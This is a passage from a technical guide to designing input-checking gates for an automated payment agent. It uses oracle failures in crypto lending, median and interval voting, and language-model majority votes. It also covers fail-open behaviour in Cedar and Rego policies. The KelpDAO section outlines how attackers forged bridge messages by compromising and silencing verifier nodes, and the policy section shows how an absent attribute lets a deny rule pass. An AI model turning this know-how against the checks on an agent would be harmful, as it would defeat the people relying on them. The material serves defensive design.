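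Chaos Labs attributes the incident to a configuration mismatch and denies that CAPO's design was at fault. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, replied that the contract's 3 percent limit was known and fixed, and that the software should have respected it. The update was the first by a newly deployed automated agent. LlamaRisk had an interest in the argument because it was asking for the right to co-sign such updates, but its technical point is easy to verify. Comparing the proposed cap with the current rate would have exposed the error before anyone sent the update.

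Chaos Labs has promised to add that comparison to its own software. It argues against a contract rule that would always keep the cap above the reported rate, because the cap must be below the reported rate when that rate is false. The comparison should therefore run when somebody changes the cap, not each time the contract uses it.

A gate's builder should treat a value and its date as one fact, so that the software updates both or neither. The gate should also update the limit and the spending total in the payment agent's budget together, because both must cover the same quarter. If the gate loads a new quarter's limit but keeps the old quarter's spending, it will refuse payments that the team can afford.

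### Averages over time

An average makes a brief false price less influential. Suppose a contract on Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, uses the arithmetic mean of the last 150 blocks. That covers 30 minutes. To raise the mean by 20 percent within a single block, an attacker needs a price x, as a multiple of the normal price, such that:

(149 × 1 + x) / 150 = 1.2

The solution is x = 31, so the attacker has to push the price to 31 times its normal level. If the attacker holds the false price for k blocks, the required multiple falls to 1 + 30/k, which is 4 for ten blocks and 2 for thirty.

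An arithmetic mean is harder to push down with false prices than to push up. A price of zero in one block lowers it by 0.67 percent, and lowering it by 20 percent takes at least thirty blocks, or six minutes, of zero prices. A geometric mean, which multiplies the 150 prices and takes the 150th root, is much harder to raise in one block, because a 20 percent rise would require a price about 750 billion times the normal one.

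Averaging delays the contract's response to real price changes. If the market falls by 20 percent and stays there, a 30-minute arithmetic mean shows a fall of 10 percent after 15 minutes and the full 20 percent only after 30. Until then, people can borrow too much against the collateral. A longer average is harder to manipulate but extends this delay.

An average also depends on other people trading. In the Blend attack, the larger loan came about 14 minutes after the false trade, with no other trades in between, so a 30-minute average that carried the last traded price forward would still have valued USTRY at about $50. Reflector already used a volume-weighted average, which gives no protection when the attacker's trade is the only one.

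Xiong and colleagues combined a time average with a circuit breaker that adapts to market conditions. In their simulated attacks, this reduced price distortion from 55.56 percent to less than 5 percent. The improvement depends on how long the simulated attacks last, and an attacker who kept going for longer in a market with little other trading would distort the price more.

### Deliberate delay

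MakerDAO, which issues the dollar token DAI against collateral, waits an hour before using a new price. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* describes a contract that stores the current price and the next one. When someone calls its update function, the next price becomes current and the contract reads a new next price from the oracle.

For example, the contract might read a price at 10:00, put it into use at 11:00 and replace it at 12:00. The price in use is therefore between one and two hours old. The delay can be shorter than intended because the contract rounds the time of each update down to the hour. If nobody calls the update function until 10:40, the contract still records 10:00, and the price read at 10:40 can take effect at 11:00, only 20 minutes later.

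The delay gives people time to notice a false price and stop it. DeFi Saver, which makes tools for managing such loans, notes that the next price is visible in advance, so a borrower at risk can add collateral before it takes effect. *OSM (Oracle Security Module)*, from MakerDAO's successor, Sky, still describes the same mechanism.

In a real crash, the contract keeps lending at the old price for up to two hours. If nobody is watching, a false price still takes effect, just an hour later. The Blend attack happened shortly after midnight on a Sunday, so an hour's delay would have helped only if an automatic alarm had woken someone with the power to act. Reflexer's *Dampened Security Module* also limits the change between consecutive prices, so a false price that nobody stops can do only limited damage at first.

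### When to ignore a surprising value

A fixed price is the most extreme limit, since it ignores every change. Aave fixed USDe's price to that of USDT, a larger dollar token, so when USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance, Aave's valuation barely moved.

LlamaRisk credits this decision with preventing potentially billions of dollars in liquidations. But it also reports that Chainlink's market price for USDe, which draws on several exchanges, moved by at most 0.65 percent that day, and acknowledges that Aave would probably have been safe with that feed too. The fixed price was clearly better than Binance's method, but not necessarily better than a good market price.

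A month later, in early November 2025, fixed prices had the opposite effect. Stream Finance issued xUSD, a token with a target price of $1.26. A theft at another service, Balancer, led depositors to withdraw money from anything they thought might be affected. Goldberg's *The butterfly effect of Balancer's theft* describes xUSD falling to $1.15 while users reported that Stream had suspended withdrawals. Stream later defaulted.

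According to CoinShares' *The xUSD collapse*, $107 million of xUSD was collateral in Euler's markets on the Plasma network at a fixed price of $1.27. The recorded price never fell, so the contracts never liquidated the loans. Euler Labs' *Euler Q1 and a Retrospective* says the collapse effectively wiped out the whole Plasma deployment, Euler's second largest. It says outdated prices let users borrow real assets against worthless collateral, and that this happened again after an attack on another project, Resolv, in March 2026. Inverse Finance's *Behind the Scenes* warned that fixed prices could delay some xUSD liquidations by weeks or months.

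| Case | Surprising price | Price the service used | Was the surprise a true loss of value? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus, May 2022 | Luna at about $0.01 | $0.107 | Yes | Shortfall of $14.2 million |
| Binance, October 2025 | USDe at $0.65 | Largely its own market price | No | False liquidations |
| Aave, October 2025 | USDe at $0.65 on Binance | The price of USDT | No | No liquidations from the false price |
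| Euler on Plasma, November 2025 | xUSD well below its target | $1.27 | Yes | Lenders could not recover their money |

The useful evidence in these cases came from outside the market price, because the size of the price drop did not show which token was sound. USDe fell 35 percent on Binance but was sound. xUSD at first fell only about 9 percent and had recovered to $1.20, about 5 percent below its target, when Goldberg wrote, but it was about to collapse. Holders could still redeem USDe with Ethena, and they withdrew about $894 million of it from Binance to do so in the seven hours after the crash. Stream offered no comprehensive proof of its reserves and had reportedly stopped withdrawals. Goldberg argues that a fixed price is suitable only when an issuer proves its reserves and redeems its tokens within a reasonable time.

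Ignoring a surprising value is right if

p × (harm from acting on it if it is false) > (1 − p) × (harm from ignoring it if it is true)

where p is the chance that it is false. That chance usually falls as the value persists. A brief drop on one exchange is probably a disturbance, but Luna's fall continued for hours. The harm from ignoring a true value also grows with time, because more people discover that they can exploit the old one. Any rule for ignoring a value therefore needs an end time, after which a person must confirm the old value or the gate must treat the fact as doubtful.

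*Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (LlamaRisk, 2025) proposed that Aave keep its fixed price for USDe only while three conditions held: Ethena refilled its redemption fund to at least $2 million within about ten minutes, its reserves covered all its tokens, and it redeemed each token for at least 99.9 cents. LlamaRisk calculated that if USDe failed, people could create up to $5.5 billion of new debt against devalued tokens before Aave reacted.

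If a condition failed, Aave would use either the redemption rate or a moving average of the market price. Each update would move this average 5 to 10 percent of the way to the current market price. At 10 percent, a single reading of 65 cents would lower an average of one dollar to 96.5 cents. If the market price stayed at 65 cents, the average would take seven updates to reflect more than half of the fall. A separate mechanism would stop new borrowing as soon as any warning sign appeared.

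Venus Protocol now handles surprising prices without deciding whether they are true. Its *DeviationBoundedOracle* contract stores the lowest and highest price from roughly the last 15 minutes. If the current price differs from either by more than a threshold, set between 5 and 50 percent for each asset, the contract uses the low price for collateral and the high price for debts when calculating how much someone can borrow. A sudden price jump therefore doesn't let anyone borrow more, while a real crash immediately reduces how much they can borrow.

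The design still has gaps. If an attacker can hold a false price for more than 15 minutes, the true price drops out of the stored range. Liquidations also still use the current price, so borrowers could lose their collateral in a false crash that passes Venus's comparison of price sources.

### Approvals, bank accounts and other facts that are not numbers

Most of the payment agent's facts are not prices, and some of these checks suit them better than others.

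Here, checks of form and consistency replace fixed limits. Many countries use international bank account numbers (IBANs), which contain two check digits. These would expose the clerk's swapped digits, since exchanging any two different digits makes the number invalid. They would not catch a thief who supplies his own valid account number. The gate can also reject an approval dated before the invoice existed, or one from a manager with no authority over that team. It can check the total size of the sanctions list too, because if thousands of names disappear overnight, the download was probably incomplete.

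A rate limit on changes to a supplier's bank account number can only count how often the number changes, because the numerical difference between two account numbers means nothing. A supplier typically changes banks once in several years, so a second change within a month warrants a phone call to check it. A new account followed by an unusually large invoice also warrants a call.

Averaging does not work for the facts the gate checks. The average of two account numbers is meaningless, and a manager has either approved an invoice or not. The budget is a number, but averaging it would still be harmful, because if a payment reduces the balance from $900 to $100, the gate must use the new figure immediately.

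Of these methods, delay is the easiest to apply to the company's payments. The company could hold payments to a supplier for three days after its account number changes, while a clerk phones the supplier to confirm the change. The clerk must use the phone number already on file, since any number in a fraudulent email will be the fraudster's. OpenZeppelin (2022) describes a blockchain version in which anyone proposing an action for an organisation must deposit a bond, and others can contest the proposal during a set period. As with MakerDAO's prices, the delay protects the company only if somebody uses it to check.

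The delay should apply only to changes that allow more payments. Finance's order to freeze payments must take effect at once, and so should a manager's withdrawal of an approval. An order to lift the freeze can wait for a second person to confirm it. If the gate reduces the budget at once but counts a refund only after the money has arrived, the employee's false entry has no effect.

None of these checks detects that a manager has been deceived. If Anna approves a convincing invoice for goods that never arrived, the approval is recent, complete and really hers. To find the fraud, the gate would need a different kind of record, such as the warehouse's delivery note.

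## Combining several sources and handling disagreement

The warehouse's delivery note helps because someone other than Anna writes it. A fraudster who has deceived Anna would have to deceive the warehouse too. A second source adds protection only if whatever corrupts the first source is unlikely to corrupt the second.

A gate with one source has nothing to check a plausible false value against. Two sources can reveal a conflict, but not which value is wrong. With three, the gate can reject one false value by majority vote. Each added source can also cause more false refusals, because it may stop reporting or disagree with the others for a harmless reason.

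Two sources are enough when stopping is safe. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on one sensor, which measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings triggered it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's corrected software compares two sensors and leaves MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because pilots can fly without MCAS. The payment agent's gate can likewise hold a payment when its two sources disagree, if the supplier can wait a day. A lending contract can't stop as safely, because it loses money if it stops liquidating during a market crash.

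### How many false reports a median survives

If at most f sources give false values, a gate that takes the median (the middle value) of 2f + 1 reports always gets a number within the range of the honest reports. The median has f reports on each side. If the median itself is false, at most f − 1 of the other reports are false, so each side has at least one honest report.

With five sources, f is 2. In this example, five exchanges report the price of ether in dollars:

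| False reports | The five reports | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,998, 2,000, 2,002, 2,003, 2,005 | 2,002 | 2,002 |
| Two | 1,998, 2,000, 2,002, 9,000, 9,000 | 2,002 | 4,800 |
| Three | 1,998, 2,000, 9,000, 9,000, 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,200 |

An attacker who controls two sources can still shift the median slightly. If both reported zero instead of 9,000, the median would fall to 1,998, the lowest honest value. A four-dollar difference rarely matters, but it could trigger the liquidation of a loan already at its limit.

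The proof assumes a trusted collector that receives one signed report from every source. The signatures prevent a source from voting a second time under another's name, but a dishonest collector could still discard the honest reports. A gate that doesn't collect the reports itself should therefore require all five.

If the gate waits for all five reports, a single offline source stops it. If it goes ahead with only three, two of them may be false and outvote the correct one. To keep working with f sources missing and f false reports among the rest, the gate needs 2f + 1 reports from the remaining sources, or 3f + 1 sources in all, which is seven when f = 2.

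Machines that must agree among themselves, without a collector, generally need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, because a faulty machine can send different values to different machines. Suppose one of four machines may be faulty. Each machine accepts a value once three machines, possibly including itself, have confirmed it, since the fourth may never answer. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is non-faulty. A non-faulty machine won't confirm two different values, so no two non-faulty machines can accept conflicting values. With only three machines and groups of two, two groups may share only one machine, and it could be the faulty one. Fewer machines can suffice if every message carries a signature and arrives within a known time.

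The company's gate collects the reports itself, so it can work with the smaller number as long as all of them arrive.

Giving sources unequal weights can undo the median's protection against false reports. On September 20, 2021, the price network Pyth briefly reported bitcoin at $5,402 while it traded at around $43,500 on major exchanges. According to FXStreet's *Bitcoin flash crashed to $5K on Pyth Network's data feed* (2021), two data sources published a price near zero, and Pyth's calculation gave them more weight than the nine others. An unweighted median of eleven reports tolerates five false ones, so it would have stayed near $43,500, and even an unweighted average would have been about $35,600.

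Pyth published the low price with a wide margin of uncertainty, but it still led to liquidations. A contract that reads only the price misses that warning. Comparing the price with another service's would also have exposed the error, because the plunge didn't appear on other platforms (Baker, 2021, *Whoops! Bitcoin briefly crashes to $5,402 on network glitch*).

### Why honest sources disagree

*ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives the example of three automated exchanges that price ether at 1,000, 1,001 and 1,200 dollars. Each sets its price from its own trades, and the prices converge only when traders buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one. Reading the sources at different times adds to the gap. If a price can move by 1 dollar a second, a reading that was correct when taken can be 10 dollars off ten seconds later.

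A gate therefore needs a tolerance, but no single tolerance suits both fresh and old readings. Keith Marzullo's interval method, developed in the 1980s, handles this by having each source supply a range that should contain the true value. The gate then looks for values that lie in at least n − f of the n ranges, where f is the number of faulty sources it must tolerate.

In the following example, the price moves by at most 1 dollar a second, and one of five sources may be false:

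| Source | Reading | Age | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2 seconds | 1,998 to 2,002 |
| B | 2,003 | 4 seconds | 1,999 to 2,007 |
| C | 1,995 | 10 seconds | 1,985 to 2,005 |
| D | 2,001 | 1 second | 2,000 to 2,002 |
| E | 2,040 | 3 seconds | 2,037 to 2,043 |

The gate sorts the ends of the ranges and moves upwards from the lowest, adding one to a count when a range begins and subtracting one when a range ends. The count reaches four at 2,000 and drops after 2,002, so the true price lies between those two values. C differs from B by 8 dollars, but their ranges overlap, so both may be honest. E's range doesn't overlap any of the others.

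If at most f sources are wrong, the method can't exclude the true value, because every correct source's range contains it. If no value lies in enough ranges, either more than f sources are wrong or the ranges are too narrow. Either way, the gate should treat the fact as doubtful.

The gate can also apply its rule to the whole range. A lender could use the low end to decide how much someone may borrow, as Venus's contract does, and liquidate only if the collateral would be inadequate even at the high end. For the payment agent, a budget somewhere between 650 and 900 dollars covers a 600-dollar invoice but may not cover a 700-dollar one.

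Someone still has to know how fast the value can move. Park and colleagues avoid this by learning the width of each range from past data, so that a source's range grows after it has missed. Like Marzullo's method, theirs then keeps the values that enough of the ranges contain. They tested it on the token INV, whose price an attacker manipulated in April 2022. Just after the manipulation, the ranges had no value in common, which a gate can use as a warning. The method's guarantee covers the share of misses over a long period, so any single range can still be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the attacker controls more sources than the method allows for.

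### A main source and a backup

Many systems have only two sources and treat one as a backup. Liquity, a service that lends its own dollar token against ether, uses Chainlink as its main price source and another oracle, Tellor, as the backup. Its contract treats a source as broken if it doesn't respond, returns a price of zero, or gives a timestamp that is zero or in the future. The contract code on Etherscan treats a source as frozen after four hours without an update. It also sets a limit of 50 percent on the change between consecutive Chainlink prices and 5 percent on the difference between the two oracles' prices.

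The table shows what Liquity's contract does when it starts from Chainlink, and what the payment agent's gate might do when it checks a new account number with both the supplier and the supplier's bank.

| Situation | Liquity | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer and agree | Uses Chainlink's price | Accepts the account |
| Both answer but differ | Uses Chainlink's price, unless it has just moved by more than 50 percent and Tellor's differs by more than 5 percent, in which case it uses Tellor's | Holds the payment while a clerk investigates |
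| Only the main source is silent | Uses Tellor's price | Holds the payment and asks the supplier again |
| Only the backup is silent | Uses Chainlink's price | Holds the payment and asks the bank again |
| Both are silent | Uses the last good price | Holds the payment |

Zellic's *_fetchPrice* examines the same logic in Prisma Finance, another lending service, and lists cases where the two price sources, Chainlink and Tellor, are in different states. If Chainlink is frozen and Tellor is broken, for instance, the contract records Tellor's failure and returns the last good price. Moar Market's *Tiered Oracle* describes a stricter rule for its own lending service, where the contract blocks every operation that needs a price if neither source has a valid, fresh one. The choice between these two defaults depends on how much harm waiting would cause.

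Liquity uses its backup source mainly to replace the main one, and seldom to check it. If Chainlink wrongly reported a 40 percent rise, the contract would accept it without comparing it with Tellor's price. The payment agent's gate compares its two sources every time, so either can stop a payment. This suits payments to new bank accounts, because they are rare and a mistake can lose the whole payment.

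A backup also needs as much protection as the main source. Liquity's *Tellor issue and fix* explains that if the contract had switched to its backup, Tellor, it would have accepted the newest price immediately, leaving no time for anyone to dispute it. An attacker could therefore have submitted a false price and used it right away. The contract never switched to Tellor on Ethereum itself. But in 2022 a group split off a copy of Ethereum, called ETHW, that included all its contracts. Chainlink, the main source, didn't supply prices there, so Liquity's copied contract classified Chainlink as frozen and switched to Tellor, and someone appears to have exploited the flaw.

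A backup that is rarely needed can also be faulty without anyone noticing. *Post-mortem 10 Apr 2025* (2025), by the oracle company Pragma, describes an outage in a feed for the euro's dollar price. The main provider changed the login details without notice, which cut Pragma off. At the same time, the secondary provider was delivering numbers with the decimal point in the wrong place. In *The oracle conundrum*, written while planning its second version, Liquity asked whether the new design should have a fallback at all.

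#### Why a gate should not split the difference

When two sources conflict, their average may match neither the true value nor either measurement. The median of two numbers is the same as their average, so it doesn't protect against one bad source the way a median of three does.

On September 17, 2026, the lending service Nostra disclosed a loss of this kind. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how an attacker created a new market for Nostra's own token, NSTR, and made a small purchase there that raised the price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Nostra's oracle, run by Pragma, already had a correct price from elsewhere and blended it with one that appears to have come from the new market. By one researcher's calculation, the blended price was about 8,306 times the real one, and tokens worth about $421 secured loans of roughly $3.5 million.

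Half of a $99 price is still almost $50. A limit on the gap between the two quoted prices would have stopped the loan, because ordinary delay can't explain a difference that large. When two values conflict, a gate should mark the fact as doubtful and look for better evidence.

### How attackers at KelpDAO chose the sources

On April 18, 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO by disabling the healthy sources that might have contradicted their false one. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and uses a bridge to move it between blockchains. The bridge keeps rsETH in reserve on Ethereum, and its rule for releasing the token depends on one input fact, a message confirming that someone has locked the same amount on another blockchain.

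A verifier run by the company LayerZero Labs checked these messages. It queried several servers, called RPC nodes, for the state of the other blockchain and signed the messages that matched. The bridge required only this one signature. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) reconstructs the attack:

1. On March 6, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which let them steal login keys.
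2. Between April 16 and 18, they altered two of LayerZero's own nodes. These nodes then gave forged answers to the verifier and correct ones to the company's monitoring tools.
3. At 16:30 UTC on April 18, they began to flood the external nodes with traffic. Once those nodes stopped answering, the verifier fell back on the two altered ones.
4. At 17:35, they used a signed message about a deposit that had never happened to release 116,500 rsETH.

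LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, adds that the altered nodes alone had not been enough to forge a message. Both accounts come from LayerZero, although the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant contributed to the later one.

If a gate ignores silent sources and follows the majority of the rest, an attacker who has falsified two of five sources gains a majority once two honest ones fall silent. The gate should therefore require a fixed number of answers, even when some sources are offline. At KelpDAO, a fixed requirement that included the external nodes would have caused a delay instead of a theft. LayerZero has since introduced a minimum number of sources, which must come from different providers, hosting environments and regions.

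The two altered nodes had looked independent because they ran on separate clusters of machines in two regions with no direct connection, but the attackers reached both after stealing one developer's login keys. The monitoring missed the problem because it relied on the nodes' own responses, and an altered node could detect where a request came from. A monitor should therefore compare the answers that the verifier itself receives with those from an outside source.

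#### The missing second verifier

If the bridge had required signatures from two verifiers, the attackers would have had to deceive both. This would have helped only if the second verifier used different nodes, because verifiers that query the same altered servers will sign the same false message.

LayerZero and KelpDAO disagreed about who was responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero first said it had recommended several. KelpDAO replied that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO disputes LayerZero's account of the $290 million exploit*. LayerZero later reported that KelpDAO had previously required two and then changed the setting to one. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. LayerZero now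 refuses to do so.

The setting was outside the scope of the usual security reviews. OpenZeppelin notes that smart contract audits examine the code and typically leave out how a project configures outside services. The gate's inventory should therefore record how many sources each fact requires, and more than one person should have to approve any change to that number.

The Defiant's *Kelp DAO accuses LayerZero of deflecting blame for $300M bridge hack* reports KelpDAO's claim that the verifier signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, which failed only because KelpDAO had paused its contracts. The false fact also spread to other services, including Aave, where the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens and borrowed $190 million against them, although the tokens no longer had any backing.

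### Sources that fail together

The stolen login keys created a common-cause fault, a single fault that makes several supposedly separate sources wrong or silent together. Taking the median protects against a limited number of false reports, so it gives no protection when one fault makes most of the reports false.

Sources often share an error because one copied another. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2012) compared websites that published stock data and flight times. The researchers expected fairly clean data but found widespread conflicts. Some websites copied their data from others, so one error could receive several votes. Voting became more accurate when the researchers left out the copies.

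Sources can be wrong on the same cases even when none copies from another. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each program on a million tests. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle, and people who work separately make mistakes on the same ones.

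Chainlink runs several versions of its node software, so a bug in one doesn't affect every node. LayerZero is developing a second program for the same reason. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that using multiple versions reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them, particularly if the programmers work from the same flawed specification.

#### One feed, many lending pools

On September 4, 2026, a single faulty price feed affected several lending pools at Vesu, a service on the Starknet blockchain. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that Pragma briefly supplied incorrect prices, which led to 47 loans being liquidated and affected about $3 million in collateral. Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended.

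The feed already combined several sources. Pragma takes their median and also supplies the number of providers and the freshness of their data, according to OpenZeppelin's (2025) description of Vesu's design. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* lists a time limit and a number of sources among the settings for each asset. These let Vesu reject a price that is too old or has too few providers. They can't establish that the providers are independent, and a median doesn't protect against a failure after it is calculated. Vesu's public account does not identify which part of the feed failed.

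The fault looked like a real market change in the pools' price data, and comparing prices across pools would have shown perfect agreement. Asymmetric Research lists Nostra as another Pragma user, so a borrower who split money between Vesu and Nostra would still have depended on one oracle.

To test whether two sources are independent, the builder can trace both feeds back and look for anything they share, such as a data provider, a cloud account, a piece of software, an administrator or a person who gains from a false value. For example, a reporting copy and a dashboard of the payment agent's budget both trace back to the accounting ledger.

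### Language models as sources

Some facts need interpretation, such as whether a manager's email amounts to an approval. A company might ask three language models and accept the majority's answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested this on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and someone must later determine the outcome. For each question, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta received the same set of up to ten web sources.

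Each model alone was right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least two of three are right would be

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The majority vote was right 82.93 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about seven such cases. More than half of the majority vote's mistakes were unanimous, so no method of counting votes could have detected them.

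The shared web sources explain some of these mistakes. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. All three models answered no because none of the pages mentioned him as a host, but he did host one. On another question, the pages pointed to the right answer, but all three models rejected it for the same reason. Separate searches might have helped with the first error but probably not with the second. Newer models would presumably score higher, but they too would struggle when the evidence lacks the answer.

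Accuracy fell to 76.11 percent in a version of the test that let each model see the others' reasoning and revise its own answer. The paper attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones, but its own counts suggest that persuasion was only a small part of the cause. 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two, while the number of wrong verdicts rose by about 80. The models' first answers must already have been worse in this version, and the paper does not explain why.

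Disagreement among the models flagged likely errors better than majority voting corrected them. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82 percent of the time, compared with 88.34 percent when all three agreed. Answers with both agreement and high stated confidence were right 97.87 percent of the time, but covered only 47 percent of the questions. The paper therefore proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

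A gate could use the same rule for the manager's email and ask the manager directly whenever the models' outputs conflict or indicate doubt. Even 97.87 percent accuracy would mean about two errors in every hundred emails, and a fraudster would write the email to get past all three models. A button in the approval system that records the manager's decision removes the need to interpret an email.

### Facts with one authoritative record

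Whether Anna's approval stands depends on a single record, as with the team's budget, so voting among copies of that record adds little. Three copies can keep the gate running when one fails, and a difference between them can reveal that someone has altered one. But if Anna approved a fraudulent invoice, all three copies will contain that approval.

A majority vote among copies of a record can make the gate less safe. Suppose Anna withdraws her approval at 10:00, and the change reaches one copy immediately and the other two a minute later. During that minute, the two outdated copies outvote the correct one, and the gate accepts an approval that Anna has withdrawn. The gate should use the copy with the highest version number or, better, query the original record.

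When the gate can't tell which copy of a fact is newest, it should rely on a fact that permits a payment, such as an approval, only if every copy agrees. If a fact forbids a payment, as a freeze does, a single copy should be enough to stop the payment. Both rules reduce false allows but increase false refusals.

To learn more about the invoice itself, the company needs records of different events. The purchase order shows what the company agreed to buy, the delivery note shows what arrived, and Anna's approval shows that she accepted the bill. If the purchase order and the invoice both list 100 chairs but the warehouse received 60, the gate can detect a problem that extra copies of the approval would not reveal.

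A second manager's approval adds protection only if it is independent of the first. If Ben approves the invoice because Anna already has, he repeats any mistake she made. He has to check the order and the delivery himself, preferably before he sees her decision.

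## Choosing what the gate does when a fact is missing

Any source that a gate consults may fail to answer. The approval system may be offline, or the supplier's bank may take a day to reply. The gate may also have marked a value as doubtful because two sources disagree. A fail-closed gate refuses the action when a needed fact is missing or doubtful, and a fail-open gate allows it. Many facts need a response between the two. The builder should choose a response for each fact, because otherwise the gate will do whatever its software happens to do after an error.

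The gate must first detect that a fact is missing, which it can't do if the feed has turned an unanswered query into an ordinary value. In their study of consumer-time validity, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure in a server that runs language models. The server was loading stored data that two customers shared when the transfer for the first customer broke off. It recorded the failure, but its index still listed the data as complete, so the second customer's agent used memory that had never been filled. In all ten runs, the agent produced a correctly formatted tool call that named the first customer, although the experiment only logged the calls and didn't execute them. Zhang and colleagues say a component that cannot complete a check should refuse or rebuild the data from scratch. For a payment gate, rebuilding means fetching the fact from its original source.

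### Six possible responses

| Response | Where it fits | What an attacker gains by silencing the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action is hard to undo and can happen later | A way to stop the company's work |
| Allow | A mistake is cheap to correct, or stopping does more harm | A way past the rule |
| Use the last good value for a limited time | The fact rarely changes | A period in which an outdated value still counts |
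| Permit only low-risk or reversible actions | The harm grows with the size of the action | Many small actions, unless the gate limits their total |
| Wait and ask the source again | Most interruptions are short | A delay |
| Ask a person | Few requests are affected, and the person has another way to find out | A hurried or overloaded reviewer |

A last-good-value rule needs a time limit, counted from when the value was true at its source, and a second response for when the limit runs out. Venus had neither when it kept lending at Luna's last accepted price. Continuing in this way can look harmless for a while, as it did in a Google network failure on July 18, 2025. According to Google's account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a control device lost its connection and the network kept running in a fail-open state with no visible effect. When the network's layout later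 changed, traffic took poor routes, and customers suffered congestion and lost data.

A gate that permits only small payments also needs a limit on their total, because fifty payments of $100 cost as much as one of $5,000. A gate that permits reversible actions should take into account who is being paid, because a company can recall a bank transfer only if the recipient still has the money and cooperates. A payment to a stranger is therefore much less reversible than one to a supplier the company has used for ten years.

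Waiting creates a queue, which can overload the source when it comes back. If 200 held payments query the ledger in the same second, the ledger may fail again. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each request waits a random time before retrying and roughly doubles the wait after each failure. The gate also has to recheck all five facts before it releases a held payment, because the other four have aged while the payment waited.

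### The case for refusing and the case for allowing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for failing closed in 1975. A mechanism that requires explicit permission tends to fail by refusing, and the people it refuses soon complain. If it instead allows everything except listed cases, it tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed. Likewise, someone will soon complain if the payment agent's gate wrongly refuses a payment, but a payment it wrongly allows may go unnoticed. Most refused payments can also be sent a day later, whereas money sent to a thief usually can't be recovered.

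The stronger reason to fail closed is that an attacker can choose when a fact goes missing. Forging an approval requires a key or a break-in, but if the gate fails open, an attacker can get past it by making the approval system unreachable, which may require only a flood of traffic.

One argument for fail-open is that most interruptions aren't caused by attacks, and nearly all the requests that arrive during one are legitimate. If the sanctions service is down for an hour, a fail-closed gate blocks about 60 payments, probably none of them to a sanctioned company. A fail-closed gate that depends on five services stops whenever any one of them does, so it can easily become the least reliable part of the system it protects. Staff will also look for a way around the gate if it needlessly refuses too many requests. And a single gate is seldom the only protection. If the bank screens every transfer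 against the same sanctions list, an hour without the company's own screening matters less.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. Failing closed makes sense when an attacker would want to hide the fact and the action can wait. Failing open makes sense when a missing fact nearly always has an innocent explanation, and either mistakes are easy to correct or delaying the action is dangerous.

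### How policy languages choose silently

A gate can fail open when a value is absent, even if its builder tested the prohibition with both true and false values. According to Cedar's security guide, the Cedar engine denies a request unless some permit rule applies, and one applicable forbid rule overrides every permit. But the engine also ignores any rule that produces an error, and reading an absent attribute is an error, so it skips a forbid rule that reads one.

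Suppose the payment agent's gate contains these two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
unless { context.sanctionsClear == true };
```

The forbid rule applies unless the screening service has cleared the supplier. If the service reports `false`, Cedar denies the payment. If the service doesn't answer and the application leaves `sanctionsClear` out of the request, the forbid rule fails with an error and Cedar ignores it. Only the permit rule is left, so Cedar allows the payment. One Cloud Please, a cloud computing blog, describes the same fault in a rule meant to keep outsiders from an administrators' endpoint. The application omitted the attribute the rule checked for outside connections instead of setting it to false, and Cedar let them in.

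The correction tests whether the attribute exists before reading it:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
unless { context has sanctionsClear && context.sanctionsClear == true };
```

When the attribute is absent, `has` returns false, the engine never reads the value and the prohibition still applies. Moving the condition into the permit rule also works, because if Cedar skips that rule, it denies by default. The gate can also check the errors that Cedar returns with each verdict and refuse any Allow that comes with an error.

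Cedar also provides a validator, which checks the rules against a schema of the expected data and reports any attribute the schema doesn't define. This catches a misspelt name before anyone uses the rule. It doesn't catch a request that leaves out an attribute the schema marks as required. To catch that, the application has to check each request against the schema too.

Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine, has a language called Rego in which reading an absent value gives "undefined" and no error. The same prohibition might look like this:

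```
default allow := false

allow if not deny

deny if input.sanctions_match == true
```

The first line seems to make refusal the default. But if `sanctions_match` is absent, the comparison is undefined, so `deny` is undefined too. In Rego, `not` turns both false and undefined into true, and `allow` becomes true. The corrected version demands evidence that the supplier is clear:

```
default allow := false

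allow if input.sanctions_match == false
```

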